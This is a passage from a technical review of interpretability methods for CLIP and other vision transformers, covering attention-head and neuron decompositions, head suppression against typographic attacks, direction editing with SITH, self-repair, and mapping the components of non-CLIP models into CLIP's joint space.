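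The background affects accuracy less after the edit in all three models. For landbirds in ViT-L/14, the difference in accuracy between the two backgrounds falls from 47.1 to 22.0 points, and for waterbirds in ViT-B/16 it nearly disappears. An edit that only made CLIP more likely to predict "landbird" would have raised accuracy for both landbird groups and lowered it for both waterbird groups. A shift like this may also have happened in ViT-H/14, but it can't explain why accuracy improved for waterbirds on land.

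Accuracy on waterbirds on water fell in every model, as expected from the second example above. The Waterbirds dataset is designed to make the background misleading, but in ordinary photographs water does make a waterbird more likely. An edited model would lose that evidence and would probably be worse at recognizing where a photograph was taken. The paper reports the edited models' accuracy only on Waterbirds, so it doesn't measure either of these effects.

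### Searching for images by one property

A head's contribution can also serve as an embedding on its own. To find images that resemble a query image in one property, Gandelsman and colleagues rank the other images by the inner product between the head's output for each image and the head's output for the query.

For one query image, a colour head returns pictures of black-and-white objects, and a counting head returns pictures with two objects. The paper shows examples like these but gives no accuracy figures, so it isn't clear how often the search works.

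The inner product also has a flaw that the examples wouldn't reveal: it includes whatever the head adds to every image, and it tends to be larger for long vectors. Suppose a head's average output is (2, 0) and its output for the query is (2, 1). One candidate has the same output as the query, and another has (4, 0). Their inner products with the query are 5 and 8, so the identical output ranks second. After the average is subtracted from all three vectors, the scores are 1 and 0, and the identical output ranks first. Such a search should therefore subtract the average and probably use cosine similarity as well.

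The ranking uses no text. The label only helps the user choose a head, and the user could instead try several heads on a few images and keep the one that works best. A fair test of a colour head would use images with known colours and objects, and check whether the head matches colours better and objects worse than the whole embedding does.

### Outlining objects with patch contributions

Summing the contributions by patch instead of by head gives a map of how strongly each part of the image contributes to the match with a text. Each patch's score is the inner product of its contribution $c_{\text{token}}^{i}$ with the embedding $t$ of a text such as "An image of a dog". Subtracting one text's map from another's shows which regions match one description better than the other.

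Some patches score highly for almost any class, so Gandelsman and colleagues subtract the average map over all ImageNet classes. Because the score is linear in the text, this amounts to

$$s_i = \langle c_{\text{token}}^{i},\; t - \bar{t}\, \rangle$$

where $\bar{t}$ is the average of the class embeddings. If a patch of sky scores 0.30 for "dog" and 0.28 for the average class, it keeps only 0.02. A patch of fur with scores of 0.12 and 0.05 keeps 0.07, and now ranks above the sky.

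They turn the map into a segmentation by marking every patch that scores above a threshold as part of the object. They compare the result with hand-drawn outlines for 4,276 ImageNet images, using three measures. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels correctly labeled as object or background. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions by their combined area, and averages this over object and background. Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well the scores rank object pixels above background pixels, without fixing a threshold.

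Pixel accuracy can be misleading for small objects. If an object fills 30% of an image, a map that labels every pixel as background gets 70% pixel accuracy but an mIoU of only 35%.

| Method | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 65.67 | 43.83 | 76.05 |
| Grad-CAM (2017) | 70.27 | 44.50 | 70.30 |
| Chefer and colleagues (2021) | 69.21 | 47.47 | 78.29 |
| Patch contributions | 75.21 | 54.50 | 81.61 |

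Patch contributions did better on all three measures than every other method tested, including three older ones not in the table. However, the map is coarse because it has only one score per patch.

The comparison doesn't show where the method would rank among segmentation systems in 2026. The methods it was compared with date from 2021 or earlier and were designed to explain a classifier's output, not trained to segment. The task was also fairly easy, since the method was given the name of the main object and only had to separate it from the background. A general segmentation system has to label every region of an image that may contain many kinds of object. In 2024, the same three researchers returned to segmentation with a method based on neurons.

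### Searching for heads to weaken

The location edit used text labels to choose heads. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, instead search for heads whose suppression improves results. They multiply a head's attention to image patches by 0.1, then rescale the weights to sum to 1. If a head gave 20% of its attention to the class token and 80% to the patches, the patches now get about 29%. They make this change while the network runs, so it also affects later layers, unlike the Waterbirds edit.

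A first experiment weakened each of the 144 heads of a Base-size Chinese-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on Chinese captions, one at a time. Weakening the best head to target raised mean recall from 79.9% to 81.1%. Mean recall is the average share of captions for which the right image appears in the top 1, top 5 and top 10 results. The best of 144 attempts will look good partly by luck, but weakening all the individually harmful heads together also helped on separate test images, where mean recall rose from 81.1% to 82.6%.

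The full method uses 1,000 captioned images to search for a good combination of heads. One version uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates lists of heads, favouring those that make each caption more similar to its own image than to the most similar wrong image. Another version learns a gate between 0 and 1 for each head by gradient descent, which is about 20 times faster. The table gives the genetic algorithm's results for OpenCLIP models, in percent.

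| Test | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the image for a caption, MS-COCO | 58.9 → 61.5 | 63.7 → 66.1 | 66.8 → 68.7 |
| Finding the image for a caption, Flickr30k | 83.0 → 84.9 | 86.9 → 88.1 | 88.7 → 89.8 |
| Zero-shot accuracy, ImageNet | 68.1 → 69.2 | 72.6 → 74.1 | 76.2 → 77.3 |

The search images came from MS-COCO, so the gains on Flickr30k show that the choice of heads also works on another set of everyday photographs. For ImageNet, the researchers ran the search again with 500 ImageNet training images added. The 11.1-point gain that the paper highlights comes from Chinese-CLIP, which improved much more than the OpenCLIP models did.

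Lin and colleagues suggest that the weakened heads encode noise or irrelevant signals. Effective solutions usually weaken 30% to 40% of all heads, which seems a large share to be noise. Their results fit a milder explanation, that many heads are of little use for matching everyday photographs with captions. On a harder retrieval test, the edited ViT-B improved from 74.8% to 77.4% on natural images but fell from 17.1% to 14.6% on synthetic ones. It also fell from 27.7% to 20.3% on images of program code, so some of the weakened heads were evidently useful for these other kinds of images.

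Weakening the heads also worked better than nearly removing them. In a Chinese-CLIP model, recall peaked when the patches' attention was multiplied by 0.1 and declined with smaller factors, so the suppressed heads still contributed something useful.

These results make the Waterbirds edit harder to interpret. Suppressing heads can improve performance on a task even when nobody knows what the heads do, so an improvement alone doesn't confirm a head's label. To support the label, the improvement has to be larger than that from a comparable edit chosen without using the label.

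### Heads that read words in images

CLIP recognizes text in images, so writing "Goose" across a photograph of a cat may lead it to classify the cat as a goose. Researchers call this a typographic attack. TextSpan's lists suggest that a few heads respond to letters. Two papers from one group look for such heads without using text descriptions.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, paste words onto images and test whether a head draws on the patches that contain them. They choose a random direction $u$ in the head's output space and let $V_j$ be the component of token $j$'s value vector along $u$. The head's output along $u$ is $F = \sum_j \alpha_j V_j$. If the class token paid slightly more attention to token $j$, this output would change at the rate

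$$\alpha_j (V_j - F)$$

where the derivative is with respect to the attention score before it is converted into a weight. A token gets a high value if the class token already attends to it and it pushes the output further along $u$ than the average token does.

Suppose a patch with text has attention weight 0.5 and $V = 4$, and two other patches each have weight 0.25 and $V = 0$. Then $F = 2$. The text patch gets 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 1, and each of the others gets 0.25 × (0 − 2) = −0.5. The method keeps only positive values, averages them separately over patches with and without text, and divides the text average by the sum of the two averages, which gives 1 here.

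The head's score is the average share over many random directions and images, so it reflects which patches the head uses without requiring any single direction to have a meaning. The researchers examine the last 20% of layers and select heads that score at least one standard deviation above their layer's average. This takes 1,280 images and less than a minute on one graphics processor.

They then make the class token attend only to itself in the selected heads. The patches' terms $c_{i,l,h}$ become zero for those heads, and the class token's own term grows because it receives all the attention.

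Only a few heads need editing. On RTA-100, a set of images with misleading words, the unedited ViT-H/14 identified the object in 53.4% of images. Editing 4 of its 512 heads raised this to 66.5%, and editing 15 raised it to 76.3%. Editing 24 gave no further improvement, with accuracy at 75.9%. This is strong evidence that a few late heads account for much of the effect of written words.

The group's other paper, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), trains a more elaborate tool for the same purpose. It learns a separate sparse dictionary for each head, which expresses the head's output as a combination of a few learned features. It scores each feature by the text-patch share described above and by clarity, the average cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the images that activate the feature. A feature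 for Siamese cats has high clarity because it activates on similar images, while a feature for a written word has low clarity because it activates on images as different as a camera lens, a poster and a shop front.

The table gives average accuracy over five OpenCLIP models, from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14. PAINT is another set of images with misleading words.

| How the heads were chosen | Ordinary images | RTA-100 | PAINT |
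|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 81.5% | 55.1% | 55.1% |
| Random directions | 81.0% | 71.7% | 74.7% |
| Dictionary, text-patch share | 81.1% | 70.8% | 71.6% |
| Dictionary, clarity score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 70.9% |

The learned dictionaries do no better here than random directions. The clarity score did best on a third attack set, Disentangling, with 82.4% against 78.7% for random directions. But the published percentages imply that this set has only 180 images, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. The two papers also report different average accuracies for the unedited models on this set, 45.6% and 51.3%. The dictionaries may still help people understand what a head responds to, but they don't seem necessary for finding the heads.

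Suppressing heads chosen by one of the dictionary scores lowered ViT-bigG/14's accuracy on ordinary images by 2.9 points, more than the average loss across models. Liu and colleagues reduce this loss to 0.4 points by suppressing a selected head only when its contribution to the class token is unusually long compared with its contributions on text-free images. For heads chosen by clarity score, the same change reduces the average loss from 1.0 to 0.2 points, but it also lowers average accuracy on RTA-100 from 69.9% to 67.7%.

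After the training-free edit, ViT-H/14 classified 14.4% of the RTA-100 images as the written word, down from 42.0%. That drop is an improvement when the words are an attack, but an unavoidable loss for anyone who wants CLIP to recognize shop signs or book covers. Both papers take their ordinary images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where reading is rarely necessary, so accuracy on those images is a poor measure of this loss.

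The edit also helps much less in larger systems that pass image features to a language model. Liu and colleagues set the outputs of selected heads to zero in the image encoders of seven such systems and asked questions about images containing misleading words. Accuracy rose by 0.01 to 1.73 points. These systems often have no class token, and their language models take the patch tokens directly as input, so words in the image can affect the answer in more ways.

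### Editing single directions

In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile and colleagues also use SITH to edit the model. They change the singular values, which set the strength of each pair of directions in a head:

$$W_{VO}' = \sum_{j} \sigma_j' \, v_j u_j^{\top}$$

Setting $\sigma_j'$ to zero removes one direction and leaves the rest of the head intact. The edit changes the weights, so it affects the head's output at every token and the input to later layers.

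For Waterbirds, Gentile and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly SITH's five phrases for each of the 4,096 directions in the last four layers concerned backgrounds or locations. They then set the singular value of every direction rated 3 or higher to zero.

| Edit to ViT-L/14 | Overall accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random singular values set to zero, average of five runs | 72.0% | 45.1% |
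| Location heads set to zero | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background directions set to zero | 82.7% | 70.6% |

This is better evidence for text labels than the original Waterbirds experiment. The language model saw only the phrases, and removing the directions it chose raised worst-group accuracy by 22.7 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it. The phrases therefore contain information about what the directions do, but they could still be wrong in detail. A direction labelled "catalina island" would be removed just as readily if it actually responded to any beach.

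The random edits match the chosen ones in number but not necessarily in strength. If background directions have larger singular values than most, removing them is a bigger edit. Shuffling the phrases among directions of similar strength in the same layer would be a stricter control.

Whether removing single directions works better than removing whole heads depends on how the heads are removed. Single directions do better in the table, where Gentile and colleagues set the location heads to zero so that neither method would need images. The original experiment, which replaced the heads' outputs with averages over a set of images, reached 84.2% overall and 72.9% in the worst group, both better than SITH. SITH's advantage is that it doesn't need those images. Tests on other tasks would be needed to show whether its finer edits also do less damage to the model's other abilities.

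In a second experiment, the researchers tried to stop CLIP from retrieving violent, sexual or otherwise unsafe content. GPT-5-mini again rated the directions, this time by how closely they related to such content. The researchers set the singular values of strongly related directions to zero and those of moderately related ones to −1, which reverses what the head writes along them. They then searched a collection of safe and unsafe items and counted a search as successful if the safe counterpart appeared in the top ten results.

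| Query | Unedited | SITH | Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe text, searching images | 29.3% | 29.5% | 46.3% |
| Unsafe image, searching texts | 38.9% | 40.4% | 62.3% |

SITH barely changed the results. Safe-CLIP, a model trained from OpenAI's CLIP for this purpose, did far better than SITH on unsafe queries but worse on safe ones. The phrases might be wrong, but even correct phrases might not have been enough, because the edit leaves the text encoder unchanged, so an unsafe text query keeps the same embedding. Earlier layers or MLP blocks may also still carry unsafe content into the image embedding.

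SITH can also strengthen directions that suit a task. Gentile and colleagues break each class name's embedding into related concepts, excluding the class names themselves, and compare these concepts with each direction's phrases. They then multiply the direction's singular value by a factor that increases with the similarity and is at least 0.8. Zero-shot accuracy rose from 76.5% to 77.5% on flowers, from 36.6% to 36.9% on aircraft and from 50.1% to 50.9% on textures. Random factors lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.3 points. The gains are consistent but small, and the gain on aircraft is no larger than the loss from random factors.

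## Describing neurons by their effect through later attention heads

Attention heads move and transform what earlier blocks have added to the tokens, much of it from neurons. ViT-B/32 has 36,864 neurons. In 2024, Gandelsman and colleagues described such neurons in words by tracing each one's output through the later attention heads to the image embedding. They did this because both simpler measures of a neuron's effect fail.

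### Why the simpler measures fail

A neuron's direct effect is nearly the same for every image, so it can't show which images the neuron responds to.

A neuron's indirect effect is the change in the embedding when the neuron's activation is replaced with its average and the rest of the network is run. This measurement can miss a neuron's role because of redundancy, where other neurons write the same concept, or self-repair, where later components change their outputs in a way that offsets the loss.

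McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied self-repair in a language model with 7 billion parameters. When they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output for a different prompt, a later attention layer added more to the score of the predicted word. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower that score, lowered it less.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair as the part of a component's direct effect that the rest of the network makes up for when the component is removed. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, but removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair when they removed individual heads in several families of language models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word.

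They attribute possibly 30% of it to normalization. Removing a head tends to shorten the residual stream vector, so normalization divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. In CLIP's final normalization, this enlargement can do little to protect zero-shot accuracy, because enlarging an embedding doesn't change its cosine similarity with any text. It would have no effect at all if the normalization had no learned shift.

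Whether later components respond at all to the removal of an earlier one is disputed. Suppose component A adds 1.0 to the correct answer's score, and a later component B always subtracts 0.4 times A's output, so together they add 0.6. Removing A also removes B's −0.4, so the score falls by only 0.6 instead of 1.0. B appears to compensate, although it still subtracts 0.4 times A's output.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair generally works like this. In four language models, they gradually weakened the signal from one or two important neurons and measured 81 later units. The contributions of 68 units changed roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it, like B. All four models did the same true-or-false task, so the result may not hold for other tasks, let alone for CLIP.

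Evidence from vision models is more limited. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, removed blocks from an image classifier that combines attention with another kind of layer. Removing all blocks of one type at once lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the total drop from removing them one at a time. Redundancy alone could produce this pattern, even if no block changed its output when another was missing.

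### The second-order effect

Neuron $n$ in layer $l$ adds the vector $p_i^{l,n} w^{l,n}$ to token $i$, where $p_i^{l,n}$ is its activation at that token and $w^{l,n}$ is its fixed output vector. Blocks only add to the residual stream, so this vector is still one of the terms in token $i$ when a later layer $l'$ begins. Head $h$ of that layer multiplies the token by its value-output matrix and by the class token's attention weight $\alpha_i^{l',h}$. Projecting the result into the joint space, and summing over tokens and all later heads, gives the neuron's second-order effect on image $I$:

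$$\phi_n^l(I) = \sum_{l'=l+1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \left( \sum_{i=0}^{N} p_i^{l,n} \, \alpha_i^{l',h} \right) P\, W_{VO}^{l',h}\, w^{l,n}$$

The term in brackets is a single number that depends on the image. The vector after it depends only on the model's weights, so each later head has one fixed vector per neuron.

For example, a neuron might have activations of 2 and 0.5 on two patches, to which a single later head gives attention weights of 0.7 and 0.1. The remaining 0.2 goes to tokens where the neuron is inactive. The attention-weighted sum of the activations is 2 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.45, so the neuron's effect through this head is 1.45 times a fixed vector. Only the multiplier changes between images, so the effect through one later head is exactly one-dimensional.

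With several heads, a neuron's effect can point in different directions for different images. Let the first head's fixed vector be (1, 0), and add a second head with the vector (0, 1) and attention weights of 0.1 and 0.6. The second head's bracket is 2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5, so the total effect is (1.45, 0.5). In a second image with the same attention weights, let the activations be 0.5 and 2. The brackets are then 0.55 and 1.25, so the effect is (0.55, 1.25), which points in a different direction. A neuron in layer 9 of ViT-B/32, counting from 0, has 24 later heads. Its effects lie near one line only if the heads' vectors are similar, a few heads dominate, or their brackets rise and fall together. Experiments are needed to determine whether any of these conditions holds.

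Gandelsman and colleagues treat layer normalization as they did for heads. Apart from small shares of the normalization shift, layer normalization changes only the length of each head's fixed vector from image to image, not its direction.

Second-order effects are already part of the heads' contributions, so the two shouldn't be added together.

### Results for ViT-B/32

To find out which layers matter, Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated the second-order effects of all the neurons in one layer at a time in OpenAI's ViT-B/32, replacing them with their averages over about 5,000 ImageNet training images. Accuracy fell most for layers 8 to 10, which come just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects. Neurons in layer 11, the last, have no second-order effect.

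For layer 9, they also replaced the activations themselves with averages and let the change carry through the later layers. The unaltered model's zero-shot accuracy is about 63%.

| Effect of layer 9's neurons | Accuracy after mean-ablation | Variance explained by the first principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order | 29.6% | 48.2% |
| Indirect | 52.3% | 11.0% |

They attribute the difference in accuracy to self-repair. Because they ablated the whole layer at once, its neurons could not compensate for one another, so most of the 22.7-point difference must arise in later layers. But some of the fall to 29.6% may not be due to self-repair, because the second-order ablation edits only the final sum and keeps every later attention weight and MLP output as recorded. This can produce an embedding that the network itself never would.

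The researchers conclude that each neuron has a significant effect on less than 2% of images. Accuracy hardly changed when they kept a neuron's effect only on the images where it was largest and replaced it with its average on all others. Accuracy dropped clearly when they replaced the effect only on the 100 images where it was largest. A layer has 3,072 neurons, so at 2% each, an average image would depend on about 61 of them, few enough for a person to look through with the help of labels.

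To test whether the effects are one-dimensional, Gandelsman and colleagues computed the first principal component $r_n^l$ of each neuron's largest effects. They then replaced every effect with its average plus a multiple of this direction, and accuracy fell by a negligible amount. However, the 48.2% in the table shows that a single direction leaves out about half of the variance. The omitted parts may cancel out across thousands of neurons, or they may carry information that isn't needed to distinguish ImageNet's classes. One direction therefore summarizes a neuron's role in this classification task well, but may do so poorly for other uses of the embedding.

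The published definition sets the multiple to the length of the effect's projection onto $r_n^l$, which discards the sign and counts the average's component along $r_n^l$ twice. A reimplementation can avoid both errors by subtracting the average first and keeping the sign.

The same sparsity and one-dimensional behaviour appeared in ViT-L/14 trained on LAION, but the largest drop from ablating a layer was smaller and the important neurons were spread over more layers.

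### Describing a neuron in words

Because $r_n^l$ lies in the joint space, it can be approximated by a weighted sum of text embeddings:

$$r_n^l \approx \sum_{j} \gamma_j^{l,n} \, M_{\text{text}}(t_j)$$

where $M_{\text{text}}(t_j)$ is the embedding of text $t_j$ and only $m$ of the weights $\gamma_j^{l,n}$ differ from zero. Gandelsman and colleagues find the texts with orthogonal matching pursuit and, unlike SITH, allow negative weights. They drew on the 10,000 or 30,000 most common English words, or on about 28,000 image descriptions that ChatGPT wrote for the ImageNet classes. The table shows some of the leading texts for three neurons in layer 9, with a minus sign where the weight is negative.

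| Neuron | From the image descriptions | From the common words |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | "Picture with falling snowflakes", −"Picture with a bucket in a construction site" | "snowy", "frost", "closings", "advent" |
| 2137 | "Photo with a lime garnish", "Close-up photo of a melting popsicle", −"Picture featuring lifeboat equipment" | "refreshments", "gelatin", "sour", "cosmopolitan" |
| 2914 | "Photo that features a stretch limousine", "Image capturing a suit with pinstripes" | "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus", "cabriolet" |

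Neuron 4 has a fairly clear theme, since even "closings" and "advent" fit winter weather. Neuron 2914 mixes cars, boats and formal clothes. Researchers call neurons like this, which respond to several unrelated concepts, polysemantic. The images with the largest effects for this neuron also include both cars and boats, and those images were chosen without any text. A mixed word list alone would be weak evidence, because matching pursuit can add stray words while correcting for the error left by earlier ones.

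The negative weights are harder to interpret. The one on the construction-site text may mean that neuron 4 pushes embeddings away from construction sites, or it may only cancel an unwanted part of another text's embedding.

In a reconstruction test, the researchers replaced each neuron's direction with a sum of between 4 and 128 text embeddings and measured accuracy on a tenth of ImageNet's validation images. With 128 texts per neuron, accuracy came close to the original. Full descriptions did better than single words, but the difference disappeared as the number of texts increased.

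As with TextSpan's long lists, the result for 128 texts is weak evidence that the texts are the right ones. By a rough calculation, matching pursuit could recover about 99% of any vector's squared length using 128 directions chosen from 30,000 random ones in this model's 512-dimensional joint space, but only about 13% using 4. The advantage of full descriptions in short lists therefore suggests that the descriptions' content matters. A control with random directions, like the one for TextSpan, would measure how much.

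### Misclassified images and segmentation

If mixed neurons write towards both a class and some unrelated objects, pictures containing those objects should sometimes be mistaken for that class. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this with generated pictures for five pairs of classes. For comparison, they also chose the added objects in three other ways: from random neurons, from descriptions of indirect effects, and from the words most similar to the difference between the two classes. The table gives the average number of misclassified pictures out of 100 over three runs.

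| Pictured class → predicted class | Second-order descriptions | Best of the three alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Horse → automobile | 5.3 | 2.8 |
| Dog → deer | 22.7 | 6.3 |
| Bird → frog | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Ship → truck | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| Ship → automobile | 7.0 | 1.3 |

The second-order descriptions did best for every pair, so they contain some information about CLIP's errors that the alternatives lack. For birds and frogs, the advantage is smaller than the variation between runs. Even for dogs and deer, CLIP classified more than three quarters of the pictures correctly, so a shared neuron poorly predicts an error on any single picture.

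Gandelsman and colleagues use the same directions to choose neurons for segmentation. For a class name, they take the 200 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions have the largest absolute dot products with the name's embedding. They average these neurons' activations on each patch, rescale the map to 0–1, and mark every patch above 0.5 as part of the object. They again test on ImageNet images with hand-drawn outlines.

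| Method | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 69.6 | 49.8 | 80.0 |
| Chefer and colleagues (2021) | 68.9 | 49.1 | 79.7 |
| Patch contributions | 76.5 | 58.1 | 84.1 |
| Neuron activations | 78.1 | 59.0 | 84.9 |

The neurons improve on patch contributions by 0.8 to 1.6 points. In the published examples, patch contributions highlight an object's most distinctive parts, while the neuron maps cover more of its area. The wider coverage suits segmentation, because an outline should include a dog's back as well as its face.

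Ignoring the sign can cause errors, because a neuron that pushes embeddings strongly away from "dog" may be active on cats, and the average would then mark the cat as part of the dog. Keeping only neurons that push towards the class would show whether this happens often.

### Neuron-head pairs in ResNet-based CLIP

Some CLIP models use a ResNet, a convolutional network, as their image encoder. Each residual block ends by setting negative values to zero, so the final embedding is not a sum over layers. The last step, an attention-pooling layer, can still be split. It treats each location of the final feature map as a token, averages these tokens to make a class token, and outputs the result of the class token's attention.

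*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) splits this step into pairs of one neuron and one head. A neuron here is one channel of the last convolutional block. With $z_{i,n}$ for its value at location $i$,

$$M(I) = \sum_{n} \sum_{h} \left( \sum_{i} \alpha_i^{h} \, z_{i,n} \right) W_{VO}^{n,h}$$

where $W_{VO}^{n,h}$ is the row of head $h$'s value-output matrix that belongs to neuron $n$. The main test model, RN50x16, has 3,072 such neurons and 48 heads, which makes 147,456 pairs.

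Each pair involves only one head, so its contribution is a number times a fixed vector, as in the example with 1.45. Apart from constant terms, the formula therefore guarantees what the paper presents as an experimental finding, that replacing every pair's contribution with its projection onto one direction leaves ImageNet accuracy at 70.7%. The direction can also be copied from the weights, so there is no need to estimate it from images as the paper does.

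When each neuron's effects are summed over the 48 heads, using one direction per neuron gives 66.9% accuracy and using four gives 70.0%. A neuron's effects in this ResNet therefore spread over several directions, whereas one direction was enough to preserve accuracy in ViT-B/32. The larger RN50x64 shows the same pattern: one direction per neuron gives 71.0%, compared with 73.9% for the full model.

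The important contributions are concentrated in a fixed set of neuron-head pairs. Keeping the top 20% of pairs and replacing the rest with their averages lowers accuracy by only about 5%. Keeping the top 10% of pairs gives accuracy nearly 38% higher than keeping the top 10% of neurons, although both keep the same number of pairs. But 20% of the pairs is more than 29,000, nearly ten times the number of neurons, so splitting neurons into pairs doesn't give people fewer components to read about.

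Neuron-head pairs can be more specific than neurons. Neuron 624 responds most to butterflies, and its texts include "wings", "butterfly" and "kite". Paired with head 21, it responds most to clothing with butterflies on it. But the pair's leading text is still only "butterfly", and its direction is much closer to that word than to "butterfly clothing". The formula suggests that this is because the text is fitted to the direction the pair writes, so it can't describe the attention weights that help determine when the pair writes. Many pairs also remain polysemantic.

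For segmentation, the paper multiplies each chosen neuron's activation map by a map of how well its head's output at each location matches the class name, then adds up the products. This method reached 26.2% mIoU on PASCAL Context, which includes many kinds of object and background to label. MaskCLIP, an earlier method, reached 22.8% with the same encoder, and a method designed for vision transformers reached 40.1% with ViT-B/16. Head maps alone gave 24.7% and neuron maps alone 16.5%, so most of the performance comes from the heads.

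The best result used 20,000 pairs per class, about 14% of the total. Segmentation using the 100 pairs closest to the class name scored only 20.0%. Good segmentation here evidently depends on adding up many loosely related pairs, so it is weak evidence that individual pairs have accurate labels.

The paper tested labels more directly on photographs of cars. It took the five pairs closest to a concept and correlated their share of each image's embedding with whether the concept was present in the image. The average correlation was 0.85 for "yellow" and 0.71 for "convertible", so the pairs did track what their labels named, though these are only two concepts.

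### Routes outside the second-order effect

A neuron can affect the embedding along paths that the formula omits. A layer 9 neuron's output may change the activations of layer 10's neurons, whose output then passes through attention layer 11. It may also pass through attention layer 10 into another patch and then through attention layer 11 into the class token. Early neurons have many more such paths, so they can be important even though their second-order effects are small. For example, the ten early neurons that Jiang and colleagues set to zero in ViT-B/16 strongly affect accuracy.

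The formula also takes the attention weights as given, although neurons help determine them. Suppose one neuron's activity raises a head's attention to a patch from 0.4 to 0.7, and another neuron has an activation of 3 at that patch. The second neuron's contribution through that head rises from 1.2 to 2.1 times its fixed vector. The formula counts the extra 0.9 as part of the second neuron's effect, even though the first neuron caused it.

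Jiang and colleagues' experiments show that this route matters. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, changing a few neurons in layer 5 or earlier changes activations in layer 6, where the outlier tokens appear. Moving the neurons' high activations to a blank token removes the outliers from the attention maps, which then show the main objects clearly. Similarly, in the ResNet encoders, the class token always attends heavily to the last image token, and fewer than 18 neurons control how heavily.

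Second-order effects are measured in the unaltered run, so they can also miss a neuron that becomes active only when others fail. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that a fully dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant component when each component is scored in the intact network. They remove the main components first, then measure how much the others' effects grow. The same procedure could work for CLIP. Researchers could ablate the neurons that contribute most to a class, rerun the network, and see which other neurons' second-order effects increase.

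## Describing the parts of vision models trained without language

The methods so far compare parts of an encoder with CLIP's text embeddings, but many vision models have no text encoder. DeiT is a vision transformer that learned to classify ImageNet photographs, and DINO learned from the same photographs without labels. Neither learned from captions, so neither has text embeddings to compare with its heads' outputs. Some models also have a different architecture from CLIP's. Swin and MaxViT restrict attention to parts of the image and merge or pool tokens, so the sum over heads derived for CLIP can't be applied to them unchanged.

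In 2024, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi addressed both obstacles. Their algorithm RepDecompose splits a model's final representation into contributions from its parts, and CompAlign maps those contributions into CLIP's joint space, where researchers can compare them with phrases. The main worry is that the resulting words may describe CLIP or the learned maps instead of the original model.

### One map for the whole representation

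CompAlign extends a simpler method. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, ran ImageNet images through a vision model $f$ and through CLIP's ViT-B/16, then fitted a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ to minimize the average of

$$\| W^{\top} f(x) + b - f_{\text{CLIP}}(x) \|^2$$

The map was kept simple so that it would change the content of the representation as little as possible. Mapped image representations can be compared with any text embedding. Vision transformers trained without labels reached 85% zero-shot accuracy at sorting ImageNet images into 17 broad classes.

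Most models also beat CLIP at naming colours, but that test had only 11 images, each a patch of a single colour. On handwritten digits and house numbers, most models did barely better than chance. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the models may not represent what distinguishes digits. The map could also be the cause, because it was fitted to ImageNet photographs, where digits rarely matter. Training a classifier directly on the model's features would tell these explanations apart.

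The training objective also affects which information from the vision model the map preserves. When the researchers trained the map to classify ImageNet images by their class names instead of predicting CLIP's embeddings, zero-shot accuracy rose by about 5% on related tasks and fell by about 11% on unrelated ones.

### RepDecompose

RepDecompose starts from the final representation and works backwards through the computation graph, the record of every operation that produced it. This works because a linear operation that reduces the number of dimensions, such as averaging over tokens, is a sum of separate terms. In an ordinary transformer, RepDecompose gives the same direct effects of heads, tokens and MLP blocks as the derivation for CLIP, and it treats layer normalization the same way.

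RepDecompose stops at nonlinear functions, so each MLP block remains one component. It can separate the heads in an attention block because concatenating their outputs is the same as padding each output with zeros and adding them.

RepDecompose handles merged tokens with the same padding. Suppose two neighbouring tokens hold one number each, 3 and 5, and a layer joins them into (3, 5) before applying the weights (0.5, 1). The result is 6.5. Since (3, 5) is (3, 0) plus (0, 5), RepDecompose assigns 1.5 to the first token and 5 to the second.

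For DeiT and DINO, Balasubramanian and colleagues analyze 65 components separately: the 12 heads and one MLP in each of the last five blocks. They add up everything earlier into a single vector. They analyze 134 components for Swin and 156 for MaxViT, whose convolutional blocks they don't split any further.

### CompAlign

The contributions $c_i$ add up to the final representation, so one linear map could translate all of them. CompAlign instead learns a separate linear map $f_i$ for each component by minimizing

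$$\mathbb{E}\left[1 - \cos\left(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\; z_{\text{CLIP}}\right)\right] + \lambda \sum_i \left\| f_i^{\top} f_i - I \right\|_F$$

The first term is small when the sum of the mapped contributions points in the same direction as CLIP's embedding $z_{\text{CLIP}}$ of the same image. The second term pushes each map towards a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

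The penalty is there because an unrestricted map could change what a component appears to do. Suppose a head's output has variance 4 along a shape direction and 1 along a texture direction. A map that stretches the texture direction threefold raises the variance along it to 9, so TextSpan would list texture first.

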